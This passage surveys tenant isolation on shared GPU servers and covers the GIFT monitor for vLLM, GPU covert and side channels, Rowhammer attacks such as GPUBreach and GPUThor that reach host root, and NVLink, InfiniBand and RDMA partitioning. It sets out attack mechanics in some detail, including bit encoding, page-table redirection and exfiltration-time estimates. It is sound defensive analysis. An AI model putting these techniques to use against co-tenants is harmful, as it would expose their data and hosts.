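The GPU service runs on a version of Lambda called Managed Instances. Ordinary Lambda runs one invocation at a time in each environment and separates the environments with Firecracker. Managed Instances instead use containers inside virtual machines that belong to one customer's account, according to AWS's *Lambda Managed Instances*. Customers are therefore still separated from each other by a virtual machine boundary, but functions that a customer assigns to the same capacity provider (a named group of machines) may have only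 containers between them. AWS treats the capacity provider as the security boundary, so a customer should use a separate one for any function it does not trust.

The 48 invocations are even less isolated from one another. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda Managed Instances execution environment*, they run at the same time in a single environment, each handled by its own worker. The environment stays active between requests, so anything one user's request leaves in memory may still be there when the next arrives. If an invocation exceeds its time limit, AWS reports an error but does not stop the code. The customer's developers have to keep their users' data separate.

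This is normal for a web service and usually works, but a bug in the serving software can expose one user's data to another without any escape from a container or virtual machine. In 2023 OpenAI briefly took ChatGPT offline after a fault in its caching system let some users see other people's chat titles and histories.

A deliberate attack can do the same thing inside the GPU. vLLM stores the intermediate results of each conversation in blocks of GPU memory and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to run their own code in the server. They changed the table lookup so that every request received the first user's blocks. When two test users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same time, the model greeted both as Alice.

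Neither MIG nor a micro-VM would have blocked this attack, because the GPU ran only its normal routines and all the memory belonged to one process. A micro-VM around tenant B's server would have kept the attacker away from tenants A, C and D, but not from B's users, who all shared that server.

### How GIFT tracks each user's data

GIFT, a system Shi and colleagues released in August 2026, puts a boundary inside the service. It relies on how most model servers divide work between the CPU and the GPU. The software on the CPU decides which requests to process and where to put their data, but rarely needs to read that data. The GPU does the calculation, using a small set of routines that move data in predictable ways.

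GIFT therefore moves control of the GPUs to a small program called the monitor, which runs in its own virtual machine. vLLM runs in another and handles only encrypted text. A request takes the following route:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts each with a key that only the user and the monitor hold.
2. vLLM groups the encrypted tokens into a batch and asks the monitor to run a GPU routine on it.
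3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records which user owns each area of memory.
4. Before each routine, the monitor checks whose data it would read and where the results would go. If the routine would mix two users' data, the monitor blocks it.
5. The monitor encrypts the answer with its owner's key before returning it to vLLM.

If an attacker in vLLM labels Alice's tokens as Bob's, the monitor tries to decrypt them with Bob's key and fails. If the attacker lists Alice's blocks as Bob's in the block table, the monitor detects that a calculation for Bob would read Alice's blocks and does not start the routine. It also blocks reads of GPU memory that has no recorded owner, which protects data left behind by earlier requests.

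Tracking data in this way is usually slow. An earlier system that followed data through individual GPU instructions made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT avoids most of that work by recording one owner for a whole area of memory. Suppose a routine adds the same list of model parameters to four users' rows of data, each 5,000 numbers long. Following every number through the routine's seven relevant instructions would take 7 × 4 × 5,000 = 140,000 steps. GIFT takes nine: one to check that the list belongs to the model, four to read the owner of each input row, and four to record that owner for the matching output row.

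The rules for each routine come from an analysis done in advance, in which a developer works out by hand which inputs affect which outputs. The tool KLEE then explores the possible paths through the routine to check that the developer has not missed any data flow. The researchers wrote rules for 29 families of routines, enough for common models such as Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

The monitor applies these rules on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier routines, so the GPU seldom has to wait. But applying them early is risky when a GPU runs several queues of work at once, because one queue could overwrite Alice's blocks with Bob's data while another is reading them. The recorded owner would then be wrong. The monitor prevents this by making a routine wait until any conflicting work in another queue has finished.

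### What GIFT costs and leaves out

On a server with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, vLLM served at most 4.1% fewer requests with GIFT, and DistServe, another serving program, served at most 2.3% fewer. GIFT used up to 1.24 extra CPU cores and less than 130 MB of extra memory. A second version, which also uses confidential computing to hide users' data from the host's software, reduced requests served by up to 10.7%, mostly because of NVIDIA's encryption of traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

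This overhead is low for a boundary between individual users, and Shi and colleagues had to change fewer than 120 lines of code in each serving program. The evidence for GIFT's security is weaker. They built one attack and explain how the monitor's rules would block it and related attacks, but they report no independent attempt to break GIFT.

An operator also has to trust the software in the monitor's virtual machine. The monitor has only 5,600 lines of code, but NVIDIA's driver, which it needs to operate the GPU, has about 1.4 million. The researchers consider this acceptable partly because they found no public vulnerabilities in CUDA from the past decade. The driver exploit that Palmiotti and Lovejoy presented in 2025 weakens that argument. GIFT still makes such a flaw harder to reach, because a compromised vLLM can send the monitor only 32 kinds of request and cannot run GPU routines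 that the operator has not registered.

GIFT does not address side channels or attacks that stop the service. It also does not guarantee correct answers, because it assumes users will notice badly degraded ones. An attacker who makes subtle changes may escape notice.

Encryption also restricts what the serving software can do. A filter that reads prompts for dangerous requests could not work in vLLM, so the operator would have to move it into the monitor, which would add to the code that must be trusted. GIFT adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, so that repeated words do not produce repeated patterns. vLLM therefore probably could not recognise when two prompts start with the same long instructions, so it could not reuse its earlier work on them.

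GIFT needs new rules for new GPU routines, and a developer still has to do part of that work by hand. If a routine's source code is unavailable, the developer can only infer how data moves through it by running it on sample inputs, which may miss a leak. Serving programs change quickly (vLLM had about 7,500 code changes in a year), but most of these affect the CPU side, where GIFT needs no new rules.

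## Leaks and faults between tasks that share a GPU

Tenants C and D can each have their own guest and MIG instance on GPU 7, but their tasks still run on the same chip. Researchers have found four ways for tasks in this position to harm each other. A task may read data that another task left in the GPU's memory, or detect another task's activity from delays in a part they share. It may also flip bits in the memory cells that hold another task's data, or exploit a flaw in the driver or firmware that manages the GPU for every tenant.

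A micro-VM controls only what a task does on the CPU. It defends well against driver flaws if each guest has its own driver, but it does almost nothing about leftover data or contention inside the GPU. It also cannot stop an attacker from flipping bits, though it can limit what the attacker gains.

### Data left in GPU memory

CPUs generally stop one program from reading another's memory, but GPUs have historically lacked such safeguards, as Wang and Oswald explain in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). The best-known flaw of this kind is LeftoverLocals, which Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. A GPU has a small, fast scratch memory beside each group of arithmetic units. On some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, a program could read whatever the previous program had left there. On one AMD card, a language model with 7 billion parameters exposed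 about 181 MB per query, enough for the researchers to reconstruct its answers. They did not find the flaw on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested.

Vendors have mostly fixed LeftoverLocals. Apple corrected the flaw in its M3 and A17 processors, though some older devices remained exposed, and Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. AMD added a mode that clears the scratch memory between programs, but an administrator has to switch it on. Anyone who shares older AMD cards between tenants should check that setting.

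A micro-VM would not have stopped this leak, because the attacker used the GPU normally and never accessed the victim's main memory. Two guests taking turns on an affected GPU would have been exposed in the same way, unless the software that switched between them wiped the scratch memory.

### Address caches and other parts that MIG does not divide

A GPU, like a CPU, keeps recent address translations in a series of caches. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's address caches behave and found that MIG instances still share the last one. If C's program fills that cache, D's next memory access takes slightly longer, and D can measure the difference. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) still lists the shared cache among MIG's limitations, which suggests that NVIDIA had not divided it on the A100 cards the paper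 discusses.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite the 2023 study and several similar later findings. In 2024 Miao and colleagues signalled between instances through the GPU's memory and its links to the host. In 2026 Gu and colleagues found that information still leaks between MIG's separate portions of the L2 cache when programs use memory barriers, which are instructions that make a program wait for its earlier reads and writes to finish.

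MIGraine, another attack from 2026, matters more for micro-VMs because it works even when each MIG instance belongs to a separate vGPU. It uses delays in the handling of page faults, which occur when a program needs a page of memory that is not in place. Running tasks in separate guests with separate drivers therefore does not remove all contention between them.

### How PAGE404 sends a message between MIG instances

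MIG instances on Grace Hopper share the counters that trigger a page's move from CPU memory to GPU memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the hardware has 256 counters in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers a 2 MB region of physical memory, and the region's physical address determines which set it uses. When a set is full, a new region takes over an old region's counter, erasing the old count.

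Two programs can use this to communicate. The receiver reads one of its own pages until it is a few reads short of the 256 that trigger a move, then pauses. To send a 1, the sender reads enough pages of its own to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing. The receiver then makes its last few reads. If the page moves to the GPU, the count was still intact and the bit is 0. If the page stays where it is, the bit is 1.

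Between two MIG instances, this covert channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

A second channel uses the driver. When a count reaches the threshold, the GPU interrupts the CPU and the driver moves the page in several stages. The request waits in the same queue as page faults, and may also wait for a lock that another memory operation holds. On a quiet machine, a program can read its page another 20 to 30 times before it moves. A sender can lengthen that delay by keeping the driver busy. This channel reached about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but only about half the runs succeeded, because the sender could not fully control how busy the driver was.

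### What a neighbour can learn from the delays

A spy can measure the same effects without any cooperation from the victim. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded how long page moves took while the victim ran a known program in another MIG instance. They trained classifiers on those recordings, then tested whether the classifiers could identify the program from new ones:

| What the victim ran | What the spy measured | Possible programs | Best accuracy | Random guess |
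|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA sample program | Driver delay | 25 | 94% | 4% |
| CPU benchmark | Driver delay | 25 | 89% | 4% |
| Language model | Driver delay | 20 | 94% | 5% |
| Small GPU calculation | Shared counters | 10 | 94% | 10% |

The CPU benchmarks did not use the GPU. For the small GPU calculations, the researchers changed the victim's programs to keep their data in CPU memory, because the counters record nothing else.

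Accuracy on the 20 language models fell to 72% when the researchers trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on Lambda, a commercial one. That figure is a better guide to a real attack, because the spy may have to train the classifier on a different machine. The classifier can also identify only models included in its training, so C could use it to learn whether a neighbour runs Llama or Qwen, but not to recognise a private model like B's.

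The researchers also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, counting both the prompt and the answer. Their estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average, for requests that ranged from 23 to 146 tokens. They used one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, and assumed it handled one request at a time. The lengths of individual requests would probably be much harder to estimate on a server that processes dozens of users' requests together.

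NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it did not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and said that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attacks do not need a shared NVLink connection, because the contention comes from the counters and the driver.

They also outline a more precise attack. A counter keeps its value after a program ends if another program is still using the GPU. In one test, 128 reads by one program and 128 by the next were together enough to move a page. A spy could bring a counter close to the threshold, let the victim run, then count how many more reads it takes to move the page. The researchers expect this to reveal the victim's read count to within 5%.

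NVIDIA is right that the demonstrated side channels are coarse, since none recovered a prompt or a weight. But its description of MIG instances as "fully isolated" is wrong for this chip, and two cooperating programs can send each other any data.

All of these tests used containers, so the spy and the victim shared a driver. Putting them in separate guests would probably weaken the driver channel, but they would still share the counters. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suspect that similar delays could appear in the vGPU software on the host. Nobody can yet test this on Grace Hopper because vGPU does not support it.

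### What 8,500 bits per second can carry

A covert channel is useful to an attacker who has taken over a task but cannot get data out through the network. Suppose D's agent has no internet access, and an attacker controls both D's task and C's, which does have access. D's task can pass secrets to C's through the GPU. At 8,500 bits per second, and ignoring errors, the times are:

| Data | Calculation | Time |
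|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 256 ÷ 8,500 | 0.03 seconds |
| 92 MB of files | 734 million bits ÷ 8,500 | 1 day |
| A 14 GB model | 112 billion bits ÷ 8,500 | About 5 months |
| 1 TB of model weights | 8 trillion bits ÷ 8,500 | About 30 years |

With a 1.5% error rate, about four of the key's 256 bits would arrive wrong. The sender could correct this by repeating the key ten times, which would still take only 0.3 seconds. The faster version of the channel would cut the time to send a terabyte to about 16 years.

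Covert channels at this speed are therefore a small risk to the weights of a large model but a serious risk to D's access tokens and encryption keys. A day is also long enough to copy the source code of many projects.

### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory chips, were once a problem only for main memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) presented the first one against an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attack caused just eight bit flips in the four banks (sections of a memory chip) tested.

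According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack cut one neural network's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. In a common 16-bit format for model weights, flipping one bit of the exponent can make a weight 65,536 times larger. A tenant who shares a GPU with the victim could carry out the attack without reading or writing any of the victim's data directly.

NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware repair damaged data. These cards probably store one ECC byte for every 16 bytes of data. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in that block and detect two, but if three flip, it may mistake the damage for a single error and change the wrong bit without reporting a problem. ECC uses 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000, and can slow the card by up to 10%. Many operators leave it off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026)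 found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC disabled by default.

### From a flipped bit to the host's memory

Three stronger attacks published in 2026 (GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach) target the GPU's page tables, which sit in the GPU's own memory.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 37 of the GPU's memory. In binary, 37 is 100101. If the attacker flips the bit worth 16, the number becomes 110101, so the entry now points to page 53. If page 53 holds another part of the attacker's page table, their program can rewrite that table and give itself access to any page on the GPU. The difficult part is getting the right tables into the right places first, and each team did this differently.

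An attacker with this power can read and change every other program's data in the GPU's memory. In tests on an A6000, *GPUBreach* stole secret keys from an encryption library and read the weights of a language model. It also changed one instruction in a standard mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to zero. This attack did not change the models' weights, so checking them would not have revealed it.

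The attack can also reach the host's memory. Each page-table entry records whether its page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. If the IOMMU is off, an attacker who changes that setting can read and write all of the host's memory. Hu, Brown and colleagues demonstrated this in *GDDRHammer*, using an ordinary user's program. Of the 25 GPUs they tested, nearly every A6000 was vulnerable. GeForge worked in a similar way, and Tom's Hardware reports that it also flipped bits on the RTX 3060, a consumer card.

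GDDRHammer works only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). When the IOMMU is on, the GPU can reach only the memory that the driver has opened to it. GPUBreach gets around this restriction without breaking the IOMMU. It corrupts driver records stored in memory that the GPU may use. The driver relies on these records, so corrupting them makes it write to the wrong part of the kernel's memory, which gives the attacker root on the host.

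### GPUThor and error correction

ECC stopped all of these attacks until August 2026, when Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to flip far more bits. Memory chips try to detect Rowhammer and refresh the rows at risk. Earlier attacks on GPUs spent much of their effort on decoy rows that distracted this defence. The GPUThor team worked out when the defence acts and concentrated on the rows that do the damage. The table uses their count of flips with ECC off:

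| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | Takes over the host with the IOMMU on | Takes over the host with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Not attempted | No |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes |

The RTX A5000 had more bit flips, at 377,552 per gigabyte. Across four card models, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three.

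With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. If each reset takes 18 minutes, the card is out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. It took less than 18 hours to cause nine such errors in one bank, after which the card reported itself as defective.

In the same campaign, ECC corrected one error wrongly and did not report it. The team used that error and the driver flaws from GPUBreach to become root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Errors that ECC did detect also helped the attackers, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds afterwards. That was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off, but too short for the GPUBreach method. Finding usable flips on a particular card took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

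The most serious result therefore depends on a single error on a single card, and the researchers assumed no one else was using the attacker's GPU. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives root access on all four models with ECC on, but the team showed this only on the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on, so its customers could not have followed NVIDIA's advice.

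Large AI servers are at less risk for now. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use stacked memory called HBM, and Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM cards they tested. They warn that the A100's error correction is no stronger, so an attacker who found a way to flip three bits there could probably use the same method.

NVIDIA updated its guidance in August to recommend using ECC and the IOMMU together, and it no longer treats ECC as a complete remedy, according to a summary from OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computers for research. It also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to use data-centre cards where security matters most. NVIDIA says a correctly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This is true of attacks that need direct access to host memory, but the attack that took over the host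 through the driver worked with the IOMMU on.

### Flaws in drivers and firmware

The IOMMU failed to stop GPUBreach because the driver used data from the GPU without adequate checks. Some of these checks are present in test versions of the driver, but NVIDIA's build process removes them from the released product. *GPUBreach* confirmed that the flaws affect driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, regardless of the GPU model, and verified this part of the attack on two other GPUs by simulating the flipped bits. It proposes that the driver copy each value from the GPU into private memory and check it before using it. That would close this route to the host even on a GPU whose memory is vulnerable.

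Flaws in the drivers for Arm's and Qualcomm's phone GPUs have also let ordinary apps corrupt the kernel's memory. An earlier research project, Thunderclap, attacked computers through malicious plug-in devices even when the IOMMU was on.

A micro-VM would make it much harder for a GPUBreach attack to reach the host. The GPUBreach tests ran directly on the host, where a driver flaw gives an attacker control of the whole machine. If C ran in a micro-VM with the whole GPU passed through to it, the program hidden in C's model file could still use GPUBreach to take over the guest's kernel, but it would need another flaw to reach the host. gVisor might not block the attack, because it leaves the driver on the host and does not inspect GPU calculations.

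GPU firmware manages the whole chip's resources and exchanges data with the driver by DMA, so a flaw in it could affect every MIG instance and every guest that shares the GPU. None of the attacks above begins with a firmware flaw, but this is weak evidence that the firmware is safe. NVIDIA's firmware is closed-source, which makes it far harder for outsiders to examine than the kernel driver, much of which is open source.

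### How well the defences work

| Defence | Leftover data | Contention | Flipped bits | Driver flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing memory between tasks | Stops the leak if the clearing is complete | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Error correction | No effect | No effect | Stops most known attacks | No effect |
| Dividing caches and counters | Little effect | Stops leaks through the divided parts | No effect | No effect |
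| Removing precise timers | No effect | Slows the attacker | Makes preparation harder | No effect |
| One tenant per GPU, driver on the host | Leaves a risk from the previous tenant | Stops leaks inside the GPU | Protects other tenants' GPU data but not the host | Little effect |
| One tenant per GPU, driver in the guest | Leaves a risk from the previous tenant | Stops leaks inside the GPU | Probably confines the attacker to the guest | Confines the attacker to the guest |

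LeftoverLocals showed that clearing a GPU between tasks has to cover its scratch memory as well as its main memory. Clearing should also cover hidden state such as Grace Hopper's counters. NVIDIA's driver resets those only when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU, which may rarely happen on a busy shared one.

ECC is worth enabling on any GDDR6 card that runs other people's code. It blocks the simpler attacks and forces an attacker to spend days preparing. It also warns the operator, because an attack usually causes many corrected errors before it succeeds. However, Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that an error ECC repairs wrongly never appears in the records. They think stronger error correction, or memory chips that count how often a program opens each row, would be a better long-term solution, but both need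 new hardware.

MIG closes the easiest channel between tenants by dividing the L2 cache. But researchers keep finding parts that NVIDIA left undivided, so an operator can't assume that the list of known shared parts is complete. Nazaraliyev and colleagues want NVIDIA to give each MIG instance its own counters and its own share of the driver's processing time. They also point out that existing tools for detecting GPU side channels rely on performance counters that MIG keeps separate for each instance, so a tool in the victim's instance would probably miss a spy in another. The host would have to monitor all the instances together.

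Removing precise timers is the weakest of these defences. A program can make its own clock by having one thread count continuously while another measures. Researchers have also attacked GPU caches without any timer, and PAGE404 measured the driver's delay by counting reads. Removing the timers would also take away a tool that legitimate developers need to make their programs run faster.

Giving each GPU to one tenant at a time is the most dependable choice because it removes contention inside the chip, including through parts that nobody has studied yet. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the GPUThor researchers also recommend it. Exclusive use does not protect the host if the tenant's code runs in an ordinary container, so the operator should also pass the GPU through to a micro-VM and clear its memory before the next tenant arrives.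 GPUs that share NVLink can still leak information to each other.

An operator who must share GPUs can choose which tasks to put together. Several tasks from tenant A could share a GPU with little risk. C and D are a poor match, because C runs an unreviewed model and D holds access tokens that a covert channel could leak in a fraction of a second.

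## Links between accelerators, cluster networks and credentials

Training jobs and the largest inference servers are too large for one machine, so they spread their work over GPUs in many machines, and those GPUs write directly into each other's memory. The operator opens these routes on purpose, so an attacker who takes over one part of a job can use them without escaping from a micro-VM. Shared files and accounts create similar routes even for a small task, such as tenant C's.

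### One exchange of gradients

Suppose tenant A's training job uses GPUs 0 to 3 on the example server and four more on a second server. Each GPU has a copy of the model and works on different training examples. For every weight it calculates a gradient, a number that indicates how to change that weight. The eight GPUs must average their gradients before they can start the next step. For a single weight, the exchange might go like this:

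1. The GPUs on each server add up their values over NVLink. The first server's values are 1, 3, 2 and 6, which make 12. The second server's are 4, 0, 5 and 11, which make 20.
2. One GPU on each server sends its total to a GPU on the other server over InfiniBand. Both now have the sum, 32.
3. These two GPUs pass the sum to their neighbours over NVLink, and every GPU divides it by eight to get 4.

Each of the four GPUs handles a quarter of the weights, so all four can use the network at once. The Hopper server in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) has eight network cards, each on its own PCIe switch.

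The second step relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between the memories of two machines while their CPUs do other work. Before training starts, A's software on each server opens a connection, called a queue pair, and registers an area of GPU memory with the network card. The card issues a memory key for that area, and the software sends the key and the area's address to the other server. The first server's card can then read a total from its GPU and send it with the second server's key. The second server's card checks the key and writes the total into that server's GPU memory.

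| Stage | Route | What limits it | Hypervisor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Guest's driver to GPU and network card | The guest's kernel and the card | Assigns the devices and fills the IOMMU's tables |
| Adding within a server | GPU to GPU over NVLink | NVLink partition | None |
| Exchange between servers | GPU to network card, then across InfiniBand to the other card and GPU | PCIe settings and IOMMU, partition key, memory key | None while data moves |
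| Sharing the result | GPU to GPU over NVLink | NVLink partition | None |

Accelerators bypass the CPU to transfer data faster. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) reports that a B200 GPU's links can carry 900 GB per second in each direction over NVLink and 50 GB per second over InfiniBand. A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of gradients at two bytes each. At those rates, each GPU needs about 0.012 seconds to send its share over NVLink in the first stage of the exchange and 0.07 seconds to send 3.5 GB over InfiniBand in the second. A program that inspected every transfer would slow down every training step.

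Micro-VMs therefore do little to separate the two halves of A's job. An attacker in the first half holds valid keys to GPU memory in the second, and could use them to falsify gradients and damage the model on both servers. Writing into that memory does not automatically let the attacker run programs in the other guest, but A should still treat the whole job as compromised.

### NVLink partitions

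In an eight-GPU server, chips called NVSwitches connect every GPU to every other. The operator divides the GPUs into partitions, and GPUs can exchange data over NVLink only within their own partition. A privileged NVIDIA program called Fabric Manager sets up these partitions. NVIDIA (2019, since updated) recommends running Fabric Manager in a small trusted virtual machine. In this arrangement, the hypervisor has Fabric Manager activate a partition, then starts the tenant's guest, which receives GPUs but cannot control the switches.

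The separation is not complete, however. On H100 and later servers, a guest's GPUs configure their links by sending special packets to Fabric Manager over NVLink. A hostile guest may control those GPUs, so a flaw in the code that processes the packets could expose Fabric Manager, which keeps all the tenants' GPUs apart.

NVIDIA supports partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) lists the 15 possible partitions on one server: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. Tenant B's three GPUs fit none of them. B would have to either rent a fourth GPU, which would require C and D to move elsewhere, or leave one of its three without an NVLink connection. The partition sizes do not affect C and D while they share GPU 7 through MIG, because a GPU in MIG mode cannot exchange data with other GPUs over NVLink.

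An operator can check the result with NVIDIA's audit tool, which reads the switches' tables and counts the links between each pair of GPUs. NVIDIA recommends running it whenever a partition starts or ends, but the tool does not support B200 and B300 servers.

Newer systems extend NVLink across a whole rack, such as the 72 GPUs of a GB200 NVL72. By default, the rack starts with one partition that joins every GPU, so an operator with several tenants has to replace it. Changing partitions later interrupts running work, and NVIDIA advises operators to pause users' tasks first. This makes it awkward to isolate a suspect GPU during an attack.

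According to NVIDIA's manual for the rack's switches, GPUs in different partitions have no communication path between them, but the partition guide from NVIDIA (2025) describes an exception. Two GPUs attached to the same Grace CPU can share a reserved part of that CPU's memory, and their requests skip the IOMMU step that keeps guests apart. If the GPUs belong to different tenants, this breaks the virtual machine boundary and the partition. NVIDIA recommends turning the feature off on any tray (a removable unit of the rack) whose GPUs do not all belong to one partition.

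### InfiniBand partition keys

InfiniBand has its own partitions. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and one distinguishes full from limited members. The network card or switch discards a packet unless its partition number matches and the sender or receiver is a full member. An operator can make a storage server a full member and the tenants' machines limited members, so that tenants can reach the storage but not each other.

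A program called the subnet manager controls partition membership, so a tenant cannot choose its own partition. The subnet manager protects these settings with a separate management key. According to NVIDIA, InfiniBand keys work as access tokens and involve no cryptography, so anyone who learns a management key can use it.

The default settings are weak because NVIDIA's management software, UFM, initially makes every host port a full member of a default partition, through which any two machines can communicate. NVIDIA advises operators to make tenants' machines limited members of that partition and give each tenant a separate partition key. Partition rules do not apply to the packets that configure the network, and at the lowest protection setting, a device returns its management key to anyone who requests it. NVIDIA's cards can block hosts from sending such packets, which matters most when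 tenants have administrator rights on a whole server. UFM now offers security profiles that apply these protections together.

NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* describes a controller, NICo, that lets tenants create partitions and attach their own machines. NICo checks that the tenant owns the partition, so an attacker with C's account could not use it to join B's partition. Every 60 seconds by default, NICo compares the network's actual membership with the intended one and removes machines that do not belong in the partitions it manages. This helps against someone who changes the network directly, but in 60 seconds an attacker could move 3 TB over a 50 GB per second link. An attacker who controls NICo itself could also change the intended membership, which the check would then enforce.

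### Memory keys

Within a partition, the memory key is often the only remaining barrier. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that anyone with a valid key and address can read or write the memory without further authentication. A leaked key, or one that covers too much memory, can expose another tenant's data without any program on the victim's CPU detecting the access.

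*A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that Mellanox cards from ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5 issued these keys in sequence, which made them easy to guess. *ReDMArk* (2021) demonstrated ways around RDMA's protections, and *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that an ordinary user could inject packets into another user's storage connection on the same machine. These results concern older hardware and software, but the key remains a simple token. A's software should register only the memory it needs and replace the keys for each job.

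### DPUs and default-deny rules

Many clouds run RDMA over Ethernet instead of InfiniBand. The memory keys work the same way, but the operator usually separates tenants with virtual networks. A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, can enforce this separation. It labels each outgoing packet with the sender's virtual network, and the receiving DPU delivers the packet only to guests in that network. If the operator manages the DPU through a connection the host cannot reach, an attacker who escapes to the host cannot change these rules.

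A default-deny rule is finer-grained and blocks every connection between tasks except those on a list. C's inference server, for example, might only need to receive requests from the gateway and read from storage. In a Kubernetes cluster, an administrator writes these rules and software on each host usually enforces them. But RDMA bypasses the operating system and all its access controls, as *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out, so rules enforced on the host do not stop it. The operator has to apply equivalent rules in the DPU or the switches. A simpler precaution is to give C and D no RDMA connection, since neither needs one.

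| Control | Who configures it | What an attacker gains by taking over that party |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink partition | Operator, through Fabric Manager | Can connect GPUs that belong to different tenants |
| InfiniBand partition key | Operator, through the subnet manager | Can put any machine in any partition |
| RDMA memory key | Tenant's own software, with the network card | Can use all the memory for which the task holds keys |
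| Virtual network on a DPU | Operator | Can read unencrypted traffic through that server and redirect it |
| Default-deny rule | Cluster administrator, or a tenant for its own tasks | Can open blocked connections within that account's authority |

### Several tenants on one network card

An attacker can use a shared network card to slow down other tenants even when every key and partition works. The card keeps details of open connections in a small cache, about 2 MB on a ConnectX-6. In *MTRDMA*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one tenant open 100 connections on such a card and send small messages over them. Another tenant's speed fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second because the card kept reloading that tenant's connection details from main memory. The link was carrying only 38 of its possible 100 gigabits per second at the time. A similar slowdown would stretch A's 0.07-second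 exchange to about two seconds, and all eight GPUs would have to wait.

Giving each tenant a separate virtual function does not stop one tenant from slowing another's network traffic. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) gave each container its own virtual function on a BlueField-3 DPU, and an attacker still cut a victim's bandwidth by 93.9%. The attacker used less than 5 gigabits per second, so a traffic limit alone might not have caught it.

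*MTRDMA* also presents a defence that limits how many connections each tenant can open. In a similar test, it reduced the victim's loss from 94.5% to 0.08%. The defence works for containers because the operator can place a check in the software library they use and a backup limit in the host's kernel. It does not work for a virtual machine that controls its network function directly, because requests to open connections never pass through the host's software, so in this case a micro-VM makes the attack harder to stop. The operator can instead give A its own network card or look for a card that enforces such limits in hardware.

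### Signals over NVLink and PCIe

A shared link can also serve as a covert channel between tasks on different GPUs. The sender keeps the link busy to send a 1 and idle to send a 0. On two V100 GPUs, *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) measured transfer times of about 28,000 clock cycles for a 0 and 68,000 for a 1, a difference that is easy to detect.

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) built a channel that carried 70,590 bits per second with a 4.78% error rate. They tested it on a server with P100 GPUs and on Google Cloud machines with V100s. The tasks ran either in the same virtual machine or on the same server without one. The channel is about eight times as fast as Nazaraliyev and colleagues' channel between MIG instances. Ignoring errors, it would send a 14 GB model in about 18 days instead of five months.

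They also found a leak between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud. Each machine had its own GPUs, but an unused NVLink connection still joined them. The attacker could learn nothing from timing across this boundary, so they used the GPU's performance counters, which included the other guest's traffic. NVIDIA had released a driver update that lets administrators restrict access to these counters. Each guest had its own driver, which is usually an advantage, but here it let the attacker install an older version without that restriction. From the counters, the attacker identified which 3D character the victim was drawing, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) above 88%.

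Zhang and colleagues demonstrated only a narrow leak, on old GPUs. They did not test NVSwitch, so their results do not show whether current partitions leak in the same way. Partitions should remove the most direct cause, because they assign each NVLink connection to only one tenant. Encrypting the links would hide the data but not how much of it is moving, and it reduces NVLink bandwidth on B200 GPUs by about 11 to 18%, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

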